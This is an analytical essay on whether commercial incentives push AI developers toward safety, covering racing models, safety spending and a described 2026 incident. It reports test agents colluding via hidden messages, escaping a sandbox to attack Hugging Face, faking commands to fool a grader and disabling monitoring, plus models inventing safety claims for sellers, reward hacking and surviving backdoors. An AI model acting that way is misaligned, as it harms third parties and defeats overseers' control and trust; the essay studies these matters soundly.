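Many companies buy AI to talk to their customers, and may want something those customers would object to. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested eight leading models in this situation. It used 32 scenarios in health care, finance, law, travel and retail, in which the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the customer.

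Each scenario had five versions of the seller's instructions. The mildest described a neutral assistant, and the most extreme made revenue the only measure of success and forbade warnings that might make a customer hesitate. Petri, the automated auditor used for the 2025 misalignment scores, played the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, with 7 or more counting as a catastrophic failure.

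Under commercial pressure, six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 41% (Grok 4.1) of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Because Claude was also the judge, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 related conversations. Both rated Claude models better than the others by about the same margin as Claude had.

Ignorance of cause and effect doesn't explain the worst cases. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a cleaning product would give off toxic gas, then recommended it as the most profitable option. Other models invented safety claims. Grok 4.1, for example, told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor.

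The models were no more cautious when the possible harm was greater. In five of them, harmful compliance scores rose with the severity of the harm. Part of that rise may have come from the judge scoring the same behaviour as worse when more was at stake.

Few sellers would write instructions as blatant as the most extreme ones, but some failures occurred under much milder instructions. Grok 4.1, told only to highlight premium products where appropriate, helped an influencer promote a supplement as an insulin alternative to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

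Nobody had trained these models to raise the shop's revenue. They failed by obeying the shop, which was paying for them, and an unscrupulous shop would see Claude's refusals as a defect. The claim that buyers want aligned AI is therefore ambiguous when the buyer and the user are different people.

### Which markets reward accuracy

Several commercial forces also push towards honesty, including concern for reputation. Publicly embarrassed by the sycophantic update, OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing its release, and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. But concern for reputation is most effective against faults that many people notice quickly. A model that misled only 2% of its users while pleasing them could escape notice for much longer.

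The law adds to this pressure. El and Zou point out that US consumer law already prohibits deceptive selling, so a shop may be liable if its assistant lies about a product. They also found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their attempt to train a model on election material, though it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

Claude Opus 4.5's record shows that a company can train a leading model to resist harmful commercial instructions and still sell it. Some buyers may even prefer the model because of that resistance. A hospital or a bank faces the consequences of what its assistant tells people, and the clients who reportedly wanted closer ties with Anthropic were in finance and health care.

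Flattery also works less well on business customers if they measure results. A logistics company can count late deliveries, and an agent can't reduce that count by pleasing the manager. In a causal influence diagram, payment then depends on the deliveries, with no important path through the buyer's opinions. A market tends to reward accuracy when the person paying bears the consequences, sees them soon enough to switch suppliers, and judges them by a standard the product can't alter.

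| Product | What brings in revenue | What the market mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics or fraud-detection software | Results that the buyer measures and bears | Accuracy |
| General chatbot sold by subscription | Users' satisfaction with answers they can only partly check | Some of each |
| Health or investment advice with slow results | Confidence at the time of purchase | Influence, unless the law or a professional body intervenes |
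| Social media feed or AI companion | Attention and attachment | Influence |
| Advertising or sales agent | Purchases by somebody else | Accurate knowledge of how to influence people |

The experiments at eBay and Meta measured how much advertisements changed people's behaviour. An advertiser with these results can spend more on the people it can sway. This is often harmless, since a person who learns of a product they need is better off. But the advertiser can't tell that person from one who regrets the purchase unless it also measures regret.

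Developers often sell one model to all of these markets, so the same system may answer questions for a hospital and sell supplements. If hospitals bring in more revenue, or would leave after a scandal elsewhere, the developer has a commercial reason to make the model refuse harmful sales instructions in every market. But it has a commercial reason not to if most of its growth comes from holding people's attention.

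## How much safety a profit-seeking company buys

A developer that could lose customers after a scandal has a reason to spend money on safety. How much it spends depends on what it stands to lose and on what else it could do with the money. The market argument's fourth premise can therefore fail even if every company wants its products to be safe, because each may sensibly spend much less on safety than the public needs.

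### Taxes and windfalls

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Some alignment work pays for itself, making it a windfall, or negative tax. Under one working definition, only profits over the next 3 to 12 months count. A project that costs $10 million now and earns $30 million in its third year is then a tax, and a start-up short of cash would treat it as one.

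The standard example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique and that it also makes models more helpful. The alignment researcher Jan Leike estimated that it accounted for 5–20% of the cost of GPT-3 Instruct, an early OpenAI model trained this way. The benefit was large. An early GPT-4 trained only to be helpful suggested targeted assassination to a tester as the best way to slow down AI progress, and OpenAI could hardly have sold a model that gave such advice.

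Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, makes a similar case for its own design. Its product splits a research task into small steps that a user can inspect, instead of giving the whole task to one large model. Customers stake their reputations on its output, so making the product easier to check also makes it easier to sell.

Advocates of windfalls also point to solar power, whose price fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 after decades of research and government support. An alignment method that is too expensive today might likewise become the cheapest way to build a good product. But buyers can measure how much power a solar panel produces, and they have no comparable way to measure whether an AI agent would stay honest in a situation nobody has tried.

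The published evidence for negative alignment taxes is uneven. One list of ten supporting papers includes methods for improving mathematical reasoning, which developers would want anyway. It also includes a paper on reducing the alignment tax of RLHF, which would be unnecessary if RLHF had no such tax. A negative tax can also lead to problems later. For example, giving extra weight to users' approval helped make ChatGPT sycophantic.

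Other alignment work more clearly makes AI systems less useful. Training image-recognition models to withstand deliberately misleading inputs can make them less accurate on ordinary ones. Delaney and colleagues point out that an agent managing a supply chain has to plan and pursue its objective persistently, so restraining those tendencies could make it less valuable.

Companies can pursue safety work for profit only when they know it is profitable. A firm that discovers this has a reason to keep it secret, so its rivals may go on treating the same work as a net cost.

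### A company that can lose only what it owns

A simple model shows how far self-interest would take a company if safety work brought in no extra sales. Suppose that spending s billion dollars on safety cuts the chance of a disaster from p₀ to p₀e^(−s), so each extra $1 billion removes 63% of the remaining risk. The company is worth W billion dollars and can't lose more than that, because a bankrupt company pays no further damages. It chooses s to minimise its spending plus its expected loss,

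s + W × p₀ × e^(−s).

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when W × p₀ × e^(−s) = 1. So the company spends

s = ln(p₀W)

and leaves a risk of 1 ÷ W. Society bears the whole loss L, so it would want the company to spend ln(p₀L) and leave a risk of 1 ÷ L.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The disaster has a 1% chance of happening if nobody spends anything on safety, the company is worth $400 billion, and the disaster would cost society $5,000 billion.

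| Who bears the loss when choosing | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $3.9 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion |
| The company, up to its full value | $1.4 billion | 0.25% | $12.5 billion |
| The company, for one disaster in ten | Nothing | 1% | $50 billion |

Another $2.5 billion of safety spending would spare society $11.5 billion in expected losses, but it would save the company less than $1 billion.

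In the last row, the company expects investigators to trace only a tenth of its possible loss to it. Its expected loss without any safety work is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 400 = $0.4 billion, and the first dollar it spends saves it only 40 cents. In this example, it spends nothing unless it expects investigators to trace at least a quarter of the loss to it. This case is plausible. Delaney and colleagues note that when a failure emerges from several companies' AI systems interacting, it might not be obvious whom to blame.

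Sales can make up some of the difference. If each safety dollar brings back b dollars in extra profit, its net cost to the company is 1 − b dollars, and the company spends ln(p₀W ÷ (1 − b)). When b is 0.5, the company that bears its full loss spends $2.1 billion and leaves a risk of 0.125%. It would choose society's level of safety if it got back 92 cents of every dollar, provided that the same work both sells and prevents the disaster.

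The gap also narrows as companies grow and have more to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts the valuation Anthropic sought for its stock-market listing at $2 trillion. In the model, a company worth that much would spend $3.0 billion on safety and leave a risk of 0.05%.

But society's loss could be far more than $5 trillion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, so spending on this scale has a precedent.

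If we use Jones's figure for the cost of a 1% risk, society would want $10.4 billion of safety spending in the model. This amount is small only because the model assumes that each additional billion removes 63% of the remaining risk. Nobody knows whether safety research works like that, and later billions may well remove a much smaller share than the first.

### Where the next dollar goes

The company in the model weighs spending money on safety against keeping it, but a real AI company could also spend that money on making its models more capable. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety.

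A forum post from September 2026 describes an equilibrium in which a company funds safety work, because it protects the brand and helps avoid lawsuits and regulation, until the last dollar earns as much there as it would in capabilities. If the next dollar of capability research returns $2, the company stops adding to safety when the last safety dollar prevents $2 of expected loss. In the example, its safety spending falls from $1.4 billion to $0.7 billion, and the remaining risk doubles to 0.5%.

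The post concludes that charities and outside researchers change almost nothing if they do safety work that a company would have paid for anyway. Suppose a charity pays for $0.5 billion of the $1.4 billion of safety work the company wanted. The company cuts its own safety spending to $0.9 billion, the risk stays at 0.25%, and the company has another $0.5 billion to spend on racing ahead. The post makes exceptions for work on extinction risks with little commercial relevance, and for people inside companies who do the job better than someone hired to improve a visible score because they care about existential safety.

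This conclusion holds only if the outside work replaces the company's own. If the charity instead finds a method that makes every safety dollar twice as effective, the company still cuts its spending from $1.4 billion to $1.0 billion, but the risk halves to 0.125%. The equilibrium can also shift. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, companies saw more commercial reason to invest in safety.

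### Racing at a loss

A disaster that killed everyone would kill the company's owners too, and they presumably value their lives above their shares. If they believe in the danger, they have a stronger motive for caution than in the capped-loss model, but competition can override even that motive.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. Being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

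When the industry's resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI's arrival.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 120 to the firm that builds it first, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. While two firms race, the chance of catastrophe is 35%, so each expects

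0.65 × 60 − 0.35 × 100 = 4.

A third firm is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, it still suffers in any catastrophe, so it expects −35. If it joins, the risk rises to 40% and all three firms expect

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100 = −16.

The third firm joins because −16 is better than −35. Every firm now expects a loss, but none can do better by dropping out alone. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita added that the same pressure can explain why firms ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm spend more on safety without falling behind.

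*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a separate model, in which competition can force firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. It also finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment, even when the risk is existential. In the capped-loss model, liability would help by making companies pay for disasters they now expect to get away with. But it couldn't make them pay more than they own unless lawmakers required insurance or advance payment.

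Limits on computing power are a less reliable remedy. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make a race among many firms safer but a race between two firms riskier.

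If one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals in the model slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one firm's restraint would achieve, and the answer is discouraging. The model follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. The danger adds up over time to a cumulative hazard H, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that lowers H by at least

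N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because one of them would win the prize at any shared pace and together they would count all of the hazard. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

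In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls only to 57%, so the lone lab achieves 27% of the rule's benefit. If the prize is small compared with what every lab would earn anyway, a little restraint by one lab can even lead the others to speed up.

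The race also cancels some of the benefit of better safety research. If the research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the labs speed up because each month they save now adds less danger, and the risk falls only to 66%. This is a setback for anyone who hopes to make alignment cheap enough to pay for itself, though two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain remains in Gan's calculations.

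Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would race at that speed. We therefore can't learn from the model whether real labs are racing this hard. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab still has the same reason to race.

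### What companies research and spend

If these models are roughly right, we should expect companies to do much of the safety work that improves their products and far less of the rest. Delaney and colleagues collected the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered how each topic might help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

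| Research topic | Papers | Main commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful, less offensive products |
| Interpreting models' inner workings | 19 | Indirect: hiring, and ideas for better models |
| Coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Sales for high-stakes uses |
| Testing for dangerous properties | 9 | Regulation and reputation |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, and restraint may make products less useful |
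| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products, if the methods work |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Weak, because any payoff is distant |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Regulation and reputation |
| Building misaligned models to study | 1 | Weak, with a risk of bad publicity |
| Safety among interacting systems | 0 | Useful products, but unclear blame for failures |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Weak, though it could permit more uses |

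The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. The pattern broadly fits the commercial explanation, with interpretability as the main exception. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this better than profit does.

"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" predicted in 2024 that companies would go on neglecting three topics: deliberately misaligned models, interacting AI systems and new designs for safe AI. Companies have since done some research close to the first topic, such as OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on the experiments that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader. The results did not make o3 look good, so companies do some of this work without an obvious commercial payoff.

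But publications are a poor guide to a company's whole effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers published up to 2025. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not counted, and that none of the companies publishes most of its research on making language models more capable. By this measure, a company would seem to care more about safety if it kept more of its capability research secret.

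Computing power is a better measure. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Gan's scenario implies a higher share, about 9%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Even if all of that had gone to research, 6% would be only about $540 million, and a good part of the total went to serving customers. This estimate leaves out salaries, and the sample week may not be typical.

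In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A small share doesn't prove that companies spend too little, since safety research may need less computing power or fewer people than capability research. But the share would have to be far larger to show that the market values the two equally.

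Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward "reliable, trustworthy, and secure AI systems", but that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. If it had found large returns, it would probably have mentioned them. But thezvi, who reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, it may spend more on safety than its investors expect.

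Companies do accept some alignment taxes in the form of delay. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns, and the Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had held back a new model that did poorly in safety evaluations. Both delays would have been expensive, since Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue.

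Promises to pause have lasted less well. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had revised its policy and would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model just because it didn't yet know how to make it safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Gan's model would predict this, because a company that pauses alone bears the full loss but gets only part of the benefit.

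The same review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave Anthropic its highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. It failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The top three also make the most capable models, but this correlation could easily arise without the market rewarding safety, because the companies with the most revenue can afford the most safety staff and testing. xAI's failing grade hasn't kept investors away from its owner, SpaceX, which listed at $1.7 trillion, though SpaceX has other businesses.

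### Which safety work sells

Dario Amodei sees overlap between safety work and what businesses buy, and customer pressure explains some of it. A customer notices within days if an agent ignores instructions, invents facts or breaks down on unusual requests, and can switch to a competitor. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for reliability and instruction-following even if they have no concern about catastrophe.

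Some of this work may also help with larger dangers. A method that keeps an agent on task through a long job could later help keep a much more capable agent acting as its developer intends, and by then the developer would know how to use it cheaply. Sceptics reply that such methods control behaviour without determining the system's goals, so they could fail against a system that deceives its overseers.

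Protection for people who aren't customers is much harder to sell. Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons protects the public, but it doesn't make the model better at anything a customer wants it to do. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do this work because of regulation and reputation, so the work depends on regulators and the public paying attention.

A company sometimes has a reason to avoid learning about a danger. Delaney and colleagues point out that if a company deliberately builds a deceptive model and learns that its safety training doesn't remove the deception, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent when a product later deceives someone. A company that writes its own safety tests also has a reason to make them easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write them only partly solves this, because the company can choose outsiders whose tests are easier.

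Customers would probably pay for an agent proven to behave well even when it thinks nobody is checking, but no seller can currently prove this. Anthropic warned investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. A rival that had only trained its model to recognise tests could show customers the same scores and might have spent much less to get them.

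## How long commercial and safety pressures might stay in step

A rough model shows how the alignment window could close while customers remain happy. Suppose AI systems do harm in two ways. Some harm comes from confusion about what an action will do, and it halves each time capability doubles. The rest comes from competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and it doubles. After c doublings, the total harm per year, in arbitrary units, is

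10 × 2^(−c) + 0.1 × 2^c.

At the start, confusion causes a hundred times as much harm as wrong goals, so greater capability makes the system much safer. Total harm stops falling when the two harms are equal, at 2^c = 10, or after about 3.3 doublings of capability. If capability doubles every six months, total harm falls for about 20 months.

| Months from the start | Harm from confusion | Harm from wrong goals | Total |
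|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 36 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. All the numbers are invented, and real failures may not change at a steady rate.

In this model, a single safety breakthrough matters much less than whether safety research can keep pace with capability. If researchers found a method that halved the harm from wrong goals, total harm would reach its minimum after 3.8 doublings of capability instead of 3.3, extending the window by only three months. But if they could halve the harm from wrong goals again every time capability doubled, that harm would stay constant and the total would never start to rise.

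Buyers may not notice when total harm starts to rise. If they see only the failures that come from confusion, their systems seem to fail 98% less after 36 months than at the start, which gives them reason to keep paying for more capability even though total harm is by then more than three times its minimum. If they also notice a tenth of the harm from wrong goals, the harm they see keeps falling until month 30, ten months after total harm began to rise.

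### Do failures really divide this way?

In one experiment, the same training reduced large models' reliance on spurious correlations but increased their reward hacking. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training, which pushes a model towards agreeing with itself, on models with known faults. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in no runs and increased it by 23% on average, but it reduced reliance on spurious correlations more than in the smaller models. The paper suggests that larger models carry out reward hacks more coherently, which would make the hacks harder to disrupt. These results cover one family of training methods and don't show how common either fault is in commercial models.

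Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer some evidence against a fast-growing second term. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

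If this continues, failures on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model can consistently give the wrong answer to a science question without pursuing a wrong goal. The measure also doesn't account for harm, so an agent that fails at random 99 times and steals a password on purpose once gets a high variance score. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

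*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* measures how much training it takes to keep a failure below a fixed limit as models grow. If the training needed grows in proportion to N^α, where N is the model's size, it takes up a shrinking share of a budget proportional to N whenever α is below 1. In open models with up to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated intentions, so both corrections would take a smaller share of such a budget in larger models.

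The result was less encouraging for a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When they didn't, it remained after safety training at four of the five model sizes. This fits the idea that companies can easily fix the faults customers report while unreported ones remain.

### What could close the window

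Harm from wrong goals is harder to see when a model can detect that someone is grading it. If people notice only 1% of that harm instead of 10%, total visible harm keeps falling until about month 40, when total actual harm is back at its starting level.

People also can't check everything that a busy agent does. If a company's reviewers can check 1,000 tasks a week and its agents do 50,000, the reviewers can check only 2% of the work. Some work is hard to check at any volume, such as a research plan whose results won't be known for years.

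Customers could lose influence over AI developers if the developers come to earn more from using their models themselves, especially for AI research. Suppose a model is worth $4 billion a year to its developer, of which $3 billion comes from customers. Losing every customer would cost the developer three quarters of the model's value. If internal use grows until it is worth $12 billion, the same loss would cost only a fifth. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. This suggests heavy internal use but doesn't show how much that use is worth. Mistakes made in internal use could also affect the next model, which no customer has yet seen.

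Competitive pressure could cut short any pause a company wants to take. According to Freedom Bunker, Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Governments may add to the pressure. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but Donald Trump refused and Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

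### A scenario in which early success misleads

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a similar course of events in the 2023 Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. His story begins with customer-service AIs that give false information, offer dangerous advice or refuse to answer reasonable questions. Companies train them to behave better, the problems become much rarer, and some people conclude that "the market takes care of it".

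Later AIs do much of the work of AI research. Some of them fake data to make their algorithms look better, and others steal money through security flaws. Companies again train against the behaviour they find, but the AIs learn to avoid getting caught, so a chart shows incidents becoming rarer as the AIs become more powerful. People who want to slow down lose the argument because a less cautious competitor would go ahead.

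The early part of the story has held up well. Training on human feedback made chatbots more pleasant and easier to sell, and commentators did take the improvement as evidence that competition helps alignment. The falling misalignment scores that Rinehart cites look much like Karnofsky's chart, although we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models became better behaved or better at passing tests. By 2026 agents were also exploiting security flaws to cheat on tasks.

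Other events fit Karnofsky's story less well. He imagined incidents becoming rare and hard to interpret, but the most serious one so far was enormous and left a huge written record. Researchers in his story can barely tell what an AI is thinking, whereas investigators in 2026 could read agents' plans to cheat in their written reasoning. Company heads also called publicly for a slowdown, though they kept releasing models. Karnofsky expected the details to be wrong and allowed that ordinary training might work as intended. We can't yet rule out the most important part of his story, in which incidents become rarer because AIs hide them, since that would look like success at first.

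### Incidents as a thermostat

Incidents could keep commercial and safety pressures in step for longer by frightening people into doing more about safety. The September 2026 forum post that described the commercial equilibrium compares this to a thermostat. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work and then fewer warning signs. People then relax, safety work declines, and the warning signs return.

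Companies adjust their safety work in response to the incidents people notice. Suppose a company tolerates one visible incident a month and does more safety work whenever it sees more than that. If people notice half of all incidents, the real rate settles at two a month. If agents get better at avoiding notice and people see only one incident in 20, the real rate settles at 20 a month, but the company feels just as safe.

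According to the post, the response can be late or uneven. Early problems may go undetected until one suddenly becomes large, and governments may do too little or too much. This feedback also stops working once AI systems can take control, because the next failure may then be a takeover instead of a warning.

The post concludes that safety work that prevents small incidents may achieve little in the long run, because people respond by relaxing, and that it could do harm if a larger incident would have led to an international treaty. This depends on the larger incident being survivable and on people learning the right lesson from it. It also assumes that companies respond to the incidents they see, which OpenAI was slow to do in 2026.

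### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI didn't know that some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a system for installing software, and then to reach the internet.

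Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying AI agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it to help the group's research into cheating.

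The agents already knew how to work out the flags, but they believed the grader would also read the record of their actions to check that they had used the intended flaw. Most of the attack was an attempt to learn more about this grader. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small tests aimed at the automatic grader, not at people, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more extensive ones.

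*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got the flag, so the grader that the agents feared didn't exist. The incident therefore combined both kinds of failure in the window model. The agents were competently pursuing the wrong goal, but they attacked another company because they were mistaken about what produced a high score. With a better causal model of the grader, they would probably have submitted the flags and stopped. The break-in might never have happened, and the cheating might have gone unnoticed.

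The incident also shows that commercial pressure had led OpenAI to build good safeguards for its products, but the tests ran without many of them. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for the original tests.

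### How the thermostat responded

The first warnings had little effect. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but it took a security alert on 19 July to prompt a full investigation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Within days the agents were communicating again.

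The large incident had a much greater effect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors models' reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with its more capable models. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training agents to stop and ask for help when a task seems impossible.

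That last change is sensible, but it is also the kind of fix Karnofsky worried about. It could teach agents to accept failure honestly, or to do so only where someone is likely to check. A lower incident rate would not show which of these they had learned.

Commercial pressure also continued. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Washington to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The extra effort hadn't ended the problem by autumn. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, notes in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

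### Liability and insurance

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

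The suit matters for the market argument because it concerns harm from a model that had no customers. Its fines may be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the fines would total $400,000, about the value of the free computing credits METR used in its investigation. A court could count many more violations. It could also order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which would deter much more strongly.

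Hyperdimensional's April 2025 essay *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* anticipated such a case. It argues that a developer should be liable if a model escapes from internal testing and harms people, but not for everything its customers do with a model, because no company could carry that much risk. This would put legal pressure on developers over internal testing, where customers put the least pressure on them. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, but thinks liability alone isn't enough.

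Insurance could create a financial incentive to measure the risk of rare failures accurately. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for a $1 billion loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses. If a demanding outside test shows that the chance is only 0.2%, the premium can fall by up to $8 million, so the developer has a good reason to pay for the test. Unlike a customer impressed by a high score, the insurer loses money if the test is too easy, because it will charge too little for the risk.

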